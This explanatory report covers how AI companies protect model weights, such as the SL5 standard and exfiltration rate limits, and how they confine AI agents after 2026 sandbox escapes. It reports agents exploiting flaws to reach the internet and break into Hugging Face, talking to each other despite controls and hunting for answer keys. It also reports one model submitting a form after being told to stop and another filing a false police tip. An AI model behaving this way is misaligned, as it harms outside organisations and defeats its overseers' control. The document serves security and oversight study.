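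An open recommendation means that GAO hasn't seen proof of a fix, so NASA may have done more than the list shows. GAO also warns that its small samples don't represent every NASA project. NASA argues against a fixed plan because existing policies let each programme choose suitable protections. A crew capsule and a distant probe do need different ones, but managers of a late, over-budget project will be tempted to drop whatever is optional. If they leave out a hardware root of trust or protected storage for spare keys, nobody can install it after launch.

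## Protecting AI model weights with high-assurance practices

Companies that train advanced AI models need to protect the model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Some protections have to be planned before the hardware is built or installed, because nobody can add a root of trust to a finished AI chip or easily shield a data centre that is already full of equipment.

Weights resemble a classified secret because one stolen copy compromises them completely. A company can replace a stolen password, but a thief with a complete set of weights can run the model on other computers, without the company's safeguards, for as long as the model is useful. The company may not notice the theft because it still has its own copy.

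A government can lock a weapon design in a safe and rarely take it out, but weights are useful only while the model is running. They sit in the memory of many chips, which answer requests from staff and often from millions of customers. Every answer is outgoing data, so the owner can't block everything that leaves. The size of the weights does make them harder to steal than most secrets. A spy can memorise a password or photograph a document, but the weights of a large model may take up a terabyte (1,000 gigabytes).

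### RAND's five security levels

The usual scale for protecting weights comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, which Nevo, Karpur and colleagues wrote for the RAND Corporation in 2024. According to Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by a company whose chief executive was one of the authors, the report identifies 38 distinct ways to attack and estimates which kinds of attacker could use each. It then defines five security levels:

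| Level | Attackers it should stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts |
| SL3 | Organised criminals and disloyal staff |
| SL4 | Ordinary operations by leading state hacking agencies |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable of those agencies |

The SL5 attacker is comparable to 1,000 people working for years with up to $1 billion and knowledge years ahead of anything public. No ordinary test can imitate such an attacker. A red team of ten people working for three months puts in 2.5 person-years, while 1,000 people working for two years put in 2,000. A claim to have reached SL5 therefore has to rest mainly on the system's design.

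### What the SL5 standard requires

Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) turned the top level into a draft list of requirements in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*. They belong to the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that brings together security staff from AI companies, government specialists and data-centre operators. Version 0.1 covers only measures that take years to prepare, and the task force expects to revise it heavily.

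The design has two layers. The outer one, the SL5 Network, has no connection to any outside network, and the company's staff develop models on it. Inside it are Weight Enclaves, which hold the weights and the few systems that need direct access to them. If a researcher wants to study why a model gives a wrong answer, the work might go like this:

1. The researcher writes an analysis program on the SL5 Network, outside the enclave.
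2. Reviewers test the program and sign it.
3. The chips in the enclave check the signature and run the program on the weights.
4. The result comes back through a gateway that limits how fast data can leave.

The standard bans interactive programming inside the enclaves, so researchers can't open a session there to try out ideas. AI models may write and run experiments without full human review, but only in confined environments outside the enclaves.

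Most of the requirements adapt something that governments already do:

| SL5 requirement | Older practice |
|---|---|
| A separate network for the most capable models | Separate networks for each level of secrecy |
| Only signed code in the enclaves | Allow-listing and secure boot |
| A limit on outgoing data | Rate limits on covert channels |
| Large transfers on encrypted drives | Moving data across an air gap by hand |
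| Two encryption devices from different makers on each link between sites | The NSA's "Rule of Two" for classified links |
| Alarmed, hardened conduit for enclave cables that leave the secure area | Protected cabling for national-security networks |
| Shielded rooms and equipment racks | US rules for rooms that hold intelligence secrets, and TEMPEST |
| Five grades of vetted staff | Security clearances |
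| Two people to approve operations on weights | Two-person control |

Some of the standard's requirements are stricter than the originals. Government rules require hardened conduit only for unencrypted traffic, while the standard also requires it for an enclave's encrypted traffic. Racks that process the most capable models must weaken radio signals by 100 decibels, even inside a shielded room, partly because an advanced model might vary its computer's emissions to send a message.

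Thiergart and colleagues call the enclaves air-gapped, but the official US definition of an air gap allows data to move only by hand. An enclave accepts code and requests from the SL5 Network and sends back answers, so it is better described as a system behind a strict gateway. The SL5 Network can also span several sites, and an attacker who taps the cable between two of them can send malformed traffic to the encryption devices. The isolation then depends on those devices having no exploitable flaw. The standard lists as an open question whether any long-distance link can withstand an attack by a nation state.

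### How long a terabyte takes to leave

The limit on outgoing data is the least conventional of these measures. Hardware enforces it, so even an attacker who controls every computer in the enclave can't send data out faster than the limit allows. Under the standard, each organisation sets its own limit.

A model with 500 billion weights, each stored as a 16-bit number, takes up 1 terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. As with covert channels, dividing this size by the transfer rate gives the time a thief needs to steal the model. The thief could first round each weight to 4 bits, which cuts the file to a quarter of its size but usually makes the model somewhat worse.

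| Limit on outgoing data | Full weights (1 TB) | Rounded weights (250 GB) |
|---|---:|---:|
| 1 Gbit/s | 2.2 hours | 33 minutes |
| 10 Mbit/s | 9.3 days | 2.3 days |
| 1 Mbit/s | 93 days | 23 days |
| 100 kbit/s | 2.5 years | 7.6 months |

If a company releases a much better model every year, the full weights of its current model would probably be out of date before a thief could copy them all at 100 kbit/s. The smaller, rounded version might still be worth stealing.

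The limit applies to each enclave separately. If ten enclaves hold the same model and an attacker controls all of them, the attacker can take a different tenth of the weights from each and have the full set in three months instead of two and a half years. A company should therefore set one limit for the whole group.

Theft of encrypted drives can bypass the rate limit. A thief who steals a drive in transit has the whole terabyte and needs only the key, and a 256-bit key can leave the enclave in less than 3 milliseconds at 100 kbit/s. The rate limit therefore protects the weights only if the keys stay in hardware that never releases them and someone accounts for every drive. Shielding also matters more for the keys than for the weights, because even the fastest laboratory channel in the earlier comparison would need about 250 years to leak a terabyte.

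### Serving customers through the limit

Thiergart and colleagues warn that the limit works only if the weights are much larger than the data the system has to send out. That is a reasonable assumption for a research system with few users but not for a popular service.

Language models produce text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. A service that sends out 1 million tokens a second, at 16 bits each, needs 16 Mbit/s. A limit on outgoing data that allows this rate also lets an attacker who takes over the whole stream send out a terabyte in about six days. Customers would notice because they would get no answers. An attacker who takes only a tenth of the stream needs 58 days and is much harder to spot.

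Compression allows a lower limit because ordinary text is predictable. If the gateway can compress answers to an average of 4 bits a token, the company can lower the limit to 4 Mbit/s, and stealing the full weights then takes 23 days. Disguising the stolen data as ordinary text doesn't get around this, since each token can then hide only about 4 bits. But the thief can also compress the weights by rounding them to 4 bits each, which brings the time back down to six days.

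Leaving out unnecessary tokens saves more. Many models write long reasoning before they answer, and the standard suggests removing it inside the enclave. If reasoning makes up nine-tenths of the tokens, removing it and compressing the rest cuts the stream to 0.4 Mbit/s. Stealing the full weights would then take 231 days, or 58 days if the thief rounds them first.

The standard avoids most of this problem by not giving the public access to the protected models. It is mainly meant for a company whose models have nearly automated AI research, so that running them internally is worth more than selling access. Such a company could still sell access to weaker models from ordinary data centres. A company that depends on selling access to its best model can't adopt the design without changes.

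The answers a model gives to customers can also be valuable to a thief. In distillation, a rival trains its own model to imitate the answers of a better one. The copy is usually worse than the original. A billion tokens of answers take up only 2 gigabytes, which could leave in under two days at 100 kbit/s, so no limit designed around the size of the weights will prevent distillation. Anthropic (2026) reports that only one of the notable cases of misuse it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 involved its Fable or Mythos class of models, and that case was illicit distillation.

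### Chips that keep weights from their own computers

In an earlier example, a device stored an encryption key and used it without ever releasing it. The SL5 standard calls for AI accelerators, the chips that do most of a model's calculations, to protect weights in a similar way.

An accelerator normally works under the control of a host computer, which runs a large operating system and can read the accelerator's memory. Confidential computing shuts the host out. The standard describes roughly this sequence:

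1. The accelerator starts, checks that the manufacturer signed its firmware, and signs a record of what it is running with a key built into the chip.
2. The system that holds the weights checks the record. If it is satisfied, it sends the weights in encrypted form.
3. The host passes the encrypted weights on without being able to read them.
4. The accelerator blocks the host from its memory, and only then decrypts the weights.
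5. It encrypts its results before it lets the host read that memory again.

Accelerators must also encrypt everything they send to one another, because large models run on many accelerators at once. They need protection against physical tampering too, since the weights have to be unencrypted while an accelerator calculates with them.

Even if every program is signed, a compromised host could steal the weights by combining programs that are harmless alone. For example, it could run one approved program to copy the weights in memory, then another to send the copy out as a result. Thiergart and colleagues found no current product that prevents this. In a 2024 research design, the chip's firmware checks that programs run in an approved order. The alternative is to merge small programs into larger ones and verify each as a whole, which doesn't need the chip maker's help but may mean more work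 for the AI company.

When the draft came out in March 2026, NVIDIA's Blackwell accelerators still relied on the host's processor to isolate memory and check code, and manufacturers' security claims excluded physical attacks. Later chips may have stronger protections, but designers have to include them before manufacturing, and developing them takes years.

Buyers must still place some trust in the manufacturer, even if a chip has every feature. The accelerator accepts any firmware the manufacturer signs, so an attacker inside the manufacturer could get malicious firmware signed, as the SolarWinds attackers did with a software update. Under the standard, buyers test a sample of chips before accepting a delivery. These tests can show that the memory isolation works but are unlikely to reveal a hidden function.

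### What Anthropic has adopted

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes more than 100 new controls that the company introduced with its model Claude Opus 4. To access model weights, staff must use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval. Their permission expires automatically. Company devices use allow-listing. About 5.2% of employees worked in security or related jobs.

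Anthropic also introduced a preliminary limit on how fast data can leave the systems that hold model weights. It did not give the rate, but it hoped eventually to set it low enough that a thief would struggle to copy the weights before someone noticed. Anthropic says that building the limit also required it to learn what data was leaving its systems and why, which helped it detect intruders.

These measures are meant to protect against criminals, terrorists, corporate spies and untargeted state campaigns, but not against a state that singles out the company or insiders who have, or can request, access to the systems that process weights. Those insiders are the employees best placed to steal a model. The aim is therefore well below SL5 on RAND's scale.

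Anthropic's *Previous goals* includes more ambitious projects that the company listed in February 2026. Among them are a small imitation of a high-security research environment, a study of confidential computing for all stages of model development, continuous vetting for high-risk jobs, and a trial in which even researchers would use models only through a controlled interface. Anthropic chose the imitation environment and a method for checking that a model's answers come from the intended weights.

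By May, Anthropic doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years. In October it reported that it had built prototype environments to measure how much isolation slows people down, but it gave no figure for the slowdown. It also said it planned to run models for inference (producing answers) in isolated environments soon. The team did little work on the physical security in the original plan, so the prototypes leave out the burden of shielded rooms and escorts.

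The doubts in May and the plans in October are compatible. It makes sense to isolate inference first, because a system that answers requests needs few kinds of data to cross its boundary, while researchers constantly need new code, data and tools.

The answer-checking prototype works on the company's live systems and is meant to detect an attacker who has secretly altered a model. In a policy proposal from June, Anthropic (2026) treats both such tampering and theft as critical safety incidents. The prototype might also help against theft, because an attacker has less room to hide stolen data in an answer if a separate system can confirm that the model would have written it.

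All of this comes from Anthropic's own account, with some details removed for security. The account is good evidence of what the company is trying to do, but weaker evidence that its controls would stop a capable attacker.

### Training on several sites and on outside data

Training is harder to fit into an enclave than inference. When a company trains one model across several data centres, the sites have to keep exchanging updates, which can be about as large as the weights. The standard requires each enclave to be in one building and bans direct network links between enclaves, so the company would have to carry the updates between sites on encrypted drives.

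Drives can carry enough data. A courier who brings one terabyte a day delivers an average of 93 Mbit/s, more than 900 times the 100 kbit/s limit. The problem is delay, because sites that normally exchange updates every ten seconds, or 8,640 times a day, could do so only once a day by courier. Thiergart and colleagues speculate that some reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the results of its own attempts, might tolerate a daily exchange. If it doesn't, a company has to fit its training into one site or accept a link that it can't fully trust.

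The standard requires all outside data to wait in a separate area until automatic screening finds no sign of an attack, such as text designed to give the model a hidden weakness. Turning a document into a simple picture protects a PDF reader, but it may not protect the model, because the harmful part may be the meaning of the text. The company also can't stop data from influencing the model, because that influence is the purpose of training.

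False alarms also create a lot of review work at this scale. If a filter wrongly flagged 0.1% of 10 billion documents, reviewing them for a minute each would take one person about 83 years of full-time work. The standard allows reviewers to check only a sample. According to the standard, no existing detector is reliable against a sophisticated attacker. This is probably the least developed part of the design, because the older practices include no good example to copy.

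### Vetting without a government

A company can ask applicants about debts and foreign contacts, but it can't search an intelligence agency's files. The standard's vetting starts with a questionnaire based on the US government's clearance form and adds interviews for the top two of its five grades. The company screens staff again every 18 months at the lowest grade and every 13 months at the highest. State laws in California and Illinois may restrict staff monitoring. The standard also has no settled method for vetting foreign staff.

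Thiergart and colleagues doubt that private vetting is enough for SL5 and say companies may need government help. Government vetting draws on far more information than private vetting, though it isn't reliable either, as the case of Aldrich Ames showed.

The rules for entering secure areas may be harder to work under. Every computer on the SL5 Network must be in a secure area, including those in ordinary research offices. Only people with the highest grade may enter without an escort, and at least two of them must be there at all times. Taken literally, these rules require the company either to give hundreds of researchers the grade meant for the custodians of its weights or to have someone escort them all day. Repairs need escorts too. If 5% of a site's 100,000 accelerators need attention each year, that is about 14 escorted jobs a day.

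The company's own security chief certifies the secure areas. The draft leaves open how much assurance this provides. The Ivanti certificates suggest some caution, since an outside laboratory and a government scheme both approved Ivanti products with serious flaws.

### Ideas and access

A rival may not need the weights if it learns how to train a similar model. RAND has extended its framework to algorithmic insights, the techniques and design knowledge behind AI progress. Its five security levels for insights correspond to the same five kinds of attacker. Insights are harder to contain than weights because they are spread across code, documents, conversations and people's memories.

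Bandwidth limits don't protect training methods, because a description of one is so small. A 500-word description can pass through a 100 kbit/s limit in about a quarter of a second, and employees who change jobs can take it with them without breaking any technical control. The company therefore has to limit how many people know the method, which slows research because colleagues can't build on work they don't know about.

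Stolen insights are less immediately useful than stolen weights, because the thief still needs chips, data and staff to train a model, while weights work as soon as someone loads them. Criminals would therefore gain little from insights, but a state with large data centres might prefer them because they can improve every later model.

People can also misuse a model without copying its weights. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes how a few contractors at data-labelling firms used a flaw to obtain a key to Anthropic's models. The flaw gave them a route to Mythos Preview, one of its most capable models, for about two weeks. Nobody took any weights. Anthropic learned about the access from an outsider's tip and closed it off within 90 minutes.

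### Preparing early or waiting

The SL5 Task Force wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it into effect within six months of deciding to. It doesn't ask them to operate at SL5 now, but it argues that they should prepare now because a company that waits until a state is trying to steal its model can't obtain new chips or shielded buildings in time.

The argument against full isolation is that it slows research and prevents a company from selling its best model online. A careful company could fall behind a careless one, which would then have the weights worth stealing. Even with full isolation, the company may still lose its ideas when staff leave.

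Whether isolation is worthwhile depends on the chance of theft, how well isolation prevents it, and the size of the company's lead, as a rough calculation shows. If isolation slows a company's research by 20%, the company loses about 2.4 months of progress in a year. If it is nine months ahead of a rival, a theft would erase that lead. Isolation that always worked would then save more time than it lost, on average, if the yearly chance of theft were above about 27%. If isolation only halved the risk, the threshold would be about 53%. With an 18-month lead, both thresholds would be half as large. The calculation leaves out the harm a thief could do with the model, which for a very capable model might matter far more than the lead.

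Nobody has published good estimates of the slowdown or the chance of theft, so it is hard to say when a company should isolate all its research. The argument for preparing early is much stronger because it depends far less on those numbers. A company can ask chip makers for better memory isolation, choose sites with room for shielding and measure outgoing data, all at little cost compared with a new data centre and while still serving customers. If it later decides it needs SL5, it can write new rules and hire guards within months, but it will have to use whatever chips the manufacturers designed years before.

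## Isolating AI systems in training and testing, and the limits of proof

Secure enclaves protect an AI model from theft, but the company that builds the model may also have to stop it from getting into other people's computers. During tests in 2026, models from OpenAI and Anthropic got onto the internet and into other organisations' computers. OpenAI has since stopped training its most advanced models with live internet access, and Anthropic has restricted access in its internal tests. The untrusted program here is the AI system itself, and the people who confine it also need it to do useful work.

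### How an AI agent differs from malware

An agent is an AI model that can act over many steps, for example by running code or browsing the web. It can do the same damage as malware, even though nobody wrote it to attack anything. Developers reward it in training for completing tasks, and it sometimes earns the reward in a way they didn't intend, which is known as reward hacking. An agent given a puzzle, for instance, may look for the answer key instead of solving it.

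Ordinary malware can do only what its makers planned, so a program like ZionSiphon can't fix its own bugs inside an isolated network. An AI agent can read an error message, rewrite its code and try again without outside help, so a list of known attacks does little to confine it. Allow-listing doesn't help much either, because the agent is an approved program and much of its job is to write new ones.

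Training can also make rare sandbox escapes more common. Suppose one attempt in a million escapes. A tester who makes 1,000 attempts has about a 0.1% chance of seeing an escape, but a training run of 10 million attempts would produce about ten. If escaping helps the agent earn its reward, training will reinforce it.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several models could exploit software flaws. It had reduced their safeguards to measure their full ability, and it relied on sandboxes to keep them off the internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the models exploited previously unknown flaws in a service that the sandboxes shared, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They also gained administrator control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters. Fortune's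 *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that they hacked four other services.

The agents were looking for answers to the test, which had 898 tasks, including 198 (22%) that no OpenAI model had ever solved. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents from communicating, but they discussed tasks with one another, and 93% of the tasks they discussed were among those 198. Most of the agents already had the right answer but continued because, according to their written reasoning, the scorer might also check how they had found it, which it didn't.

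OpenAI found that attempts to probe the limits of the sandbox had become more common during one of the training runs behind the main model, and that training had reinforced them. Some agents refused to take part and called it unethical. Their refusal did little good, because a sandbox with many agents must contain all of them, including the least restrained.

Outside experts dispute that the escape was brilliant. In Gulf News' *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios*, Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University, calls the security of the sandboxes "extremely lax". Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade of the security company SentinelOne, who sits on an OpenAI advisory council, calls the incident negligence.

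The evidence partly supports them. OpenAI could not have patched flaws that nobody knew about. But it gave supposedly isolated agents a shared service with its own internet access. One of its teams had also seen an agent get online without permission in late May. The leaders who handled a related security incident in early July did not know how serious this was.

### Software flaws and open connections

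In other incidents, someone had left the connection open. Computertrends' *Firma řízená agenty* recounts Anthropic's disclosure that its models had got onto the internet three times during misconfigured tests and entered the real systems of three organisations. Cumhuriyet's *OpenAI, yapay zeka modellerinin sınırların dışına çıktığını açıkladı* describes a similar mistake at Irregular, which tests models for OpenAI. The imaginary target in one of its tests had the same domain name as a real website, and an OpenAI model attacked the real one.

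The UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave models internet access for a test that began on 25 July, so that they could download tools as a human attacker would. Its instructions named several systems as off-limits. OpenAI reports that the institute identified 19 cases in which models went beyond the scope of the test. Two involved an OpenAI model, and the rest involved models from another company.

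OpenAI had a second escape on 20 September. The New Indian Express' *OpenAI to train AI models without internet access* reports that a model in training found a misconfigured setting and reached an outside chatbot, whereas the models in the July escape exploited a software flaw.

The owner needs different precautions for each kind of failure. No patch exists for an unknown flaw, so the owner has to remove the service that contains it or cut that service's own connection. A wrong setting is easier to catch, because an engineer can try to reach the internet from inside the sandbox before every run. But the engineer will test only the routes they think of, and an agent may try thousands of others. If the owner has deliberately allowed internet access, written instructions are the only barrier, and the British test shows that models don't always follow them.

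### OpenAI's offline world

On 23 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it would train its frontier (most advanced) models without live internet access. According to a company statement in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026), OpenAI had already moved this training into an "offline world" before 20 September, when the model being trained got out of it. OpenAI then stopped the training, strengthened the isolation and resumed on 1 October.

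The offline world is a large, indexed store of saved web pages. Agents can search it, open pages and practise using applications. If an agent fills in a form, nobody receives it. Saved pages go out of date, and a copy of an online shop can't deliver goods. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports that OpenAI considers the live internet unnecessary for training and for most testing. The restriction will last until better safeguards justify wider access, but the company has not said what those safeguards would be.

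OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) describes several layers of isolation. Each agent works in a sandbox that gives it few privileges. A virtual machine separates its work from the physical computer, and network and cloud controls cut the whole cluster off from the internet. An agent that breaks out of its sandbox should therefore still be inside the virtual machine. IANS's *Rogue AI threat* quotes OpenAI's requirement that the boundary hold even when agents make "sustained, sophisticated attempts to breach it". Designers of military gateways have long assumed that attackers will make such attempts, but it is new for a company to assume this of its own product.

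OpenAI now monitors what its models do as well as isolating them. Monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing power used for the monitored activity, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the monitors flagged the September escape within 15 minutes and that a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. A central control can halt the models' output within 35 seconds of an order to stop, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*.

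Eighteen minutes is fast for a security team, but how much an agent can do in that time depends on its connection. At 100 kbit/s it could send out about 13.5 megabytes, and at 1 Gbit/s about 135 gigabytes. The slow connection would protect a terabyte of weights but not someone else's server, because an attack on a server may need only a few kilobytes.

OpenAI also replayed the July incident through its newer monitors. The monitors raised an alarm about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox, more than 30 hours before the break-in at Hugging Face. This is encouraging but fairly weak evidence, because OpenAI had used what it learned from that incident to improve its monitoring. The September alert is better evidence, since nobody knew in advance what the model would do.

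### Red teams made of AI agents

OpenAI uses groups of its most capable models to attack the isolation around its other models by trying to reach the internet, cross security boundaries and contact agents they shouldn't be able to contact. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that the red team still found weaknesses, including in almost every service that OpenAI had left connected after July for metrics, logging and authentication. OpenAI says it has patched software, tightened its network restrictions and told the suppliers.

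OpenAI now includes these results in its safety cases, which are written arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. If the red team finds a serious vulnerability, the argument for continuing the training run fails until someone fixes it.

A red team's results are harder to interpret when it finds little. In its October statement, OpenAI claimed only that the agents found no route to the internet that they could *easily* exploit while hiding from the monitors. A model with more time or skill might do better.

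One way to estimate how many holes remain is to have two teams search independently and see how far their findings overlap. If the teams find n₁ and n₂ flaws, and m of these are the same, the estimated total is:

N = n₁n₂ / m

Suppose one team finds 20 flaws, the other finds 15, and 10 appear on both lists. The estimate is 30 flaws in all. The teams have found 25 between them, so about five are still undiscovered. Biologists use the same method to estimate the number of fish in a lake.

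The method assumes that each team's chance of finding a flaw doesn't depend on whether the other team found it. Two teams of similar AI models probably break that assumption, because they tend to find the same easy flaws and miss the same hard ones. This makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low. If two identical teams find the same 20 flaws, for example, the formula gives a total of 20, implying that none remain. An owner would learn more by giving the second search to human experts or to another company's model.

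A model's abilities also change during training, so a sandbox that contained it in the first week may not contain it in the tenth. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that OpenAI recommends repeating the attacks with checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved partway through training. This keeps the attackers almost as capable as the model they stand in for, though always slightly behind it.

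### Anthropic's restrictions

On 9 October, two weeks before OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic restricted live internet access across its internal evaluations. It had looked beyond its cybersecurity tests and found more cases of Claude, its AI model, doing things on real websites that it shouldn't have. The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards* describes several. One model ran commands on a university's server after a scientific tool there returned an error. Another submitted an online form after being told to stop before submitting. In a separate run, a model sent the police a tip containing invented information, which the system treated as spam.

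Anthropic said that these cases had minimal effects and were much less serious than the incidents it had disclosed in July and September. But the police tip shows that a model with an open connection can do harm without exploiting a flaw, because anyone may fill in a public form. Removing the connection prevents this kind of harm, whereas security patches and a hardened sandbox do not.

Anthropic moved some public tests offline and stopped using others. It says the restrictions will stay until it can show that its safeguards and monitoring are reliable. In tests, its new blocking tools stopped all of the reported cases, but Anthropic already knew about those cases. It is also fixing training tasks that rewarded models for getting around restrictions on their tools. That may matter more in the long run, because a model that has not learned to look for gaps will try to get around the sandbox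 less often.

### Comparison with an air gap

Erik Vaughan, a cybersecurity entrepreneur, points out in a talk reported by Computertrends that OpenAI's agents ran in July on cloud computers shared with other work, and that a software setting kept them offline rather than a physical disconnection. OpenAI's newer design is much stronger, but it is not an air gap.

| | Air-gapped system | OpenAI's offline training |
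|---|---|---|
| What stays connected | Nothing | Agents can reach approved tools, approved agents and saved web pages; staff still have to run the cluster |
| Who maintains it | A small number of people on site | Many researchers and engineers, who keep changing the training tasks |
| How data comes in | By hand | Through the systems that supply saved pages and software |
| How results leave | By hand, after a check | Staff read the results, and the trained model goes into use |

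If network and cloud controls block a system's internet access, anyone who can change those controls can restore it. A single wrong setting was enough to allow the September escape.

Maintenance is probably the largest practical difference. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI θα εκπαιδεύει τα προηγμένα μοντέλα της χωρίς πρόσβαση στο διαδίκτυο* (2026) reports, citing an OpenAI security engineer, that thousands of researchers build, change and test the environments in which models train. The software on an isolated pump may stay the same for a year, but a training cluster changes constantly, and any change could open a connection by mistake.

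Data diodes could carry some of the traffic, such as the saved web pages coming in. Logs have to go out, and an agent could hide data in them, so they should have a strict format and a low rate limit. The receiving computer should never treat them as instructions. Logging in needs messages in both directions, so the owner would have to put a separate login server inside.

The trained model also leaves the cluster. Iran could keep its centrifuges inside Natanz, but OpenAI trains a model to use it elsewhere. Once the model passes a safety review, employees can connect it to the wider internet and to the company's messages and code. Isolation therefore protects outsiders only during training, and even the best sandbox only delays the problem if the model behaves well offline but badly once connected.

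### Moving researchers to Iowa

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune that cutting AI data centres off from the internet would in practice mean moving the research teams into them. He doubted that the added security would justify this burden for a company acting alone. The anonymous OpenAI engineer had complained in September about people who asked why the company didn't simply unplug its models, when training needs so many tools and resources. But the engineer also called sandboxing a tractable problem, according to *OpenAI Cuts Off Frontier AI Models From Live Internet*.

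OpenAI's offline world addresses part of Adler's objection. It removes the models' access to the internet without moving any researchers, so most companies could copy it. It doesn't address his point about physical separation, which would also protect against a wrong network setting.

As a compromise, researchers could work in a secure office near their homes, connected to the data centre by a private cable that never joins the internet. Vaughan recommends such lines for power grids, waterworks and payment systems, and notes that electricity companies already own so much spare fibre that they rent it out. The office would be part of the isolated system and would need the same guards, escorts and phone bans. These restrictions would be a burden, but researchers could bear them more easily than a move to Iowa.

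Incidents delay work too. OpenAI paused some of its most important training for two weeks in the summer and 11 days in September, a total of 25 days, or about 7% of a year. If stricter isolation had prevented both pauses, it would have saved time overall that year as long as it slowed the same work by less than 7%. The comparison is rough, because the pauses covered different work and OpenAI used them partly to prepare for a more capable model. It also leaves out the harm to Hugging Face. OpenAI says its stricter standards have themselves brought "great cost and delays to frontier research".

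Adler's remark about acting alone is the hardest to answer. A company that isolates its research pays the whole cost, while much of the benefit goes to others whose servers its agents might otherwise attack. A rule for all companies would remove the competitive disadvantage. OpenAI and Anthropic acted within two weeks of each other without such a rule, which suggests that fear of another incident is a fairly strong incentive by itself. But they took the cheaper step, so their example is little evidence of whether any company would take the expensive one.

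### What a proof about a sandbox covers

A sandbox is a good candidate for formal verification because its job is easy to specify. A program inside may use only the channels on a list. The seL4 proof applies to every possible program, including malicious ones and AI agents. If the proof's assumptions hold, no agent can break the kernel's rules, however intelligent it is.

But the proof would not have prevented the September escape, because a verified kernel still allows a channel that somebody added by mistake. An owner can reduce this risk by writing a short policy, such as "no path leads from an agent to the internet", and having a program check every new configuration against it. This takes far less work than verifying a kernel, because the program simply follows the connections in a network diagram, but the diagram has to match the real network.

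Most of a training cluster also cannot be formally verified today. A cluster has many thousands of accelerators, whose drivers are large and change often, while the verified versions of seL4 run on a single processor core. Verified software could sensibly run the gateway at the edge, where all traffic passes through a small program, while ordinary software runs the training inside.

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes something close to this for models that have finished training. Its data centres would divide the system into strict compartments, connect them with data diodes and use formally verified rules for passing messages. RAND says proven technology is enough to build them today, but it recommends detailed design and prototypes as the next step. It also accepts that fixed software, limited connections and restricted access make the design unsuitable for general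 use. Fixed software would probably be acceptable for an emergency service that asks a model the same kinds of question every day, but it would not work for researchers who change their programs every hour.

### Proving that a model behaves well

People have proved facts about small neural networks. In *Reluplex* (2017), Guy Katz and colleagues studied networks for an experimental system that helps drones avoid other aircraft. Each network had five inputs, such as the distance to the other aircraft, and 300 artificial neurons. The team proved, for example, that a certain score stays below a fixed limit whenever the other aircraft is far away and much slower. The proof covered every combination of inputs in that range, which testing could not do.

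The method doesn't extend easily to language models. Each of the 300 neurons can be on or off, which gives up to 2^300 combinations. An efficient prover can rule out most of them at once, but Katz and colleagues showed that the general problem is NP-complete. A large language model has hundreds of billions of weights. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, it can receive 10^5,000 different 1,000-token prompts.

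Specifying what a model must do may be a bigger problem than the model's size. The drone's designers could write their requirements as limits on a few numbers, but there is no agreed way to do this for a general-purpose model. The rule "do not submit a false police report" is clear to a person and far easier to formalize than "do no harm", but a mathematical version would still have to define a police report, falsehood and submission for any text on any website.

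Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro argued in *Provably Safe Systems* (2023) that proof is nevertheless the only path to controllable AI that surpasses people. They reason that even a superintelligent machine can't do what is mathematically impossible. A powerful AI could write a program and a proof that the program meets human requirements, and a small, trusted checker could reject any mistake. For skills that exist only inside a neural network, they hope that AI tools will extract the learned method and rewrite it as ordinary code that people can verify. They also want hardware that won't run without proof that it is following the rules, such as a chip that stops unless it keeps receiving permission.

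*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, including Tegmark and Omohundro, turns this into a more general programme with three parts:

- A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect the world.
- A safety specification states which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier produces a proof, or a limit on the probability of failure, that the system meets the specification if the world model is right.

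For an AI system that controls part of an electricity grid, the world model would contain equations for the flow of power and a range of possible demand. The specification might require the frequency to stay between 49.5 and 50.5 hertz. A verifier could check each command before it reached the grid and replace any it couldn't approve with one from a simpler controller. This doesn't require a theory of what happens inside the AI system. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency committed £59 million to Dalrymple's own version of the programme, called Safeguarded AI.

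In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson accepts that proofs work for some software but doubts that they can give strong guarantees about the physical world. A proof concerns symbols, which only approximate real objects. The threats that worry people most, such as a new disease, involve human bodies and societies that nobody can model accurately. Even a perfect model would need initial measurements that nobody can make. Dickson also doubts that advances in AI will soon remove these obstacles, and notes that a guarantee about a physical machine lasts only while someone keeps inspecting it.

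The disagreement is mostly about how much weight the world model can bear. Let ε be the proven limit on the chance of harm if the model is right, and δ the chance that the model is wrong in some way that matters. Then:

P(harm) ≤ ε + δ

If a proof puts the chance of failure at no more than one in a million, but there is a 5% chance (δ) that the proof's model of the system is wrong, the overall limit is only about 5%, and a better proof barely lowers it. δ can be small for a sandbox, because engineers understand processors well and can test them, but it could be almost anything for a claim that an AI model's advice will never help anyone to cause an epidemic.

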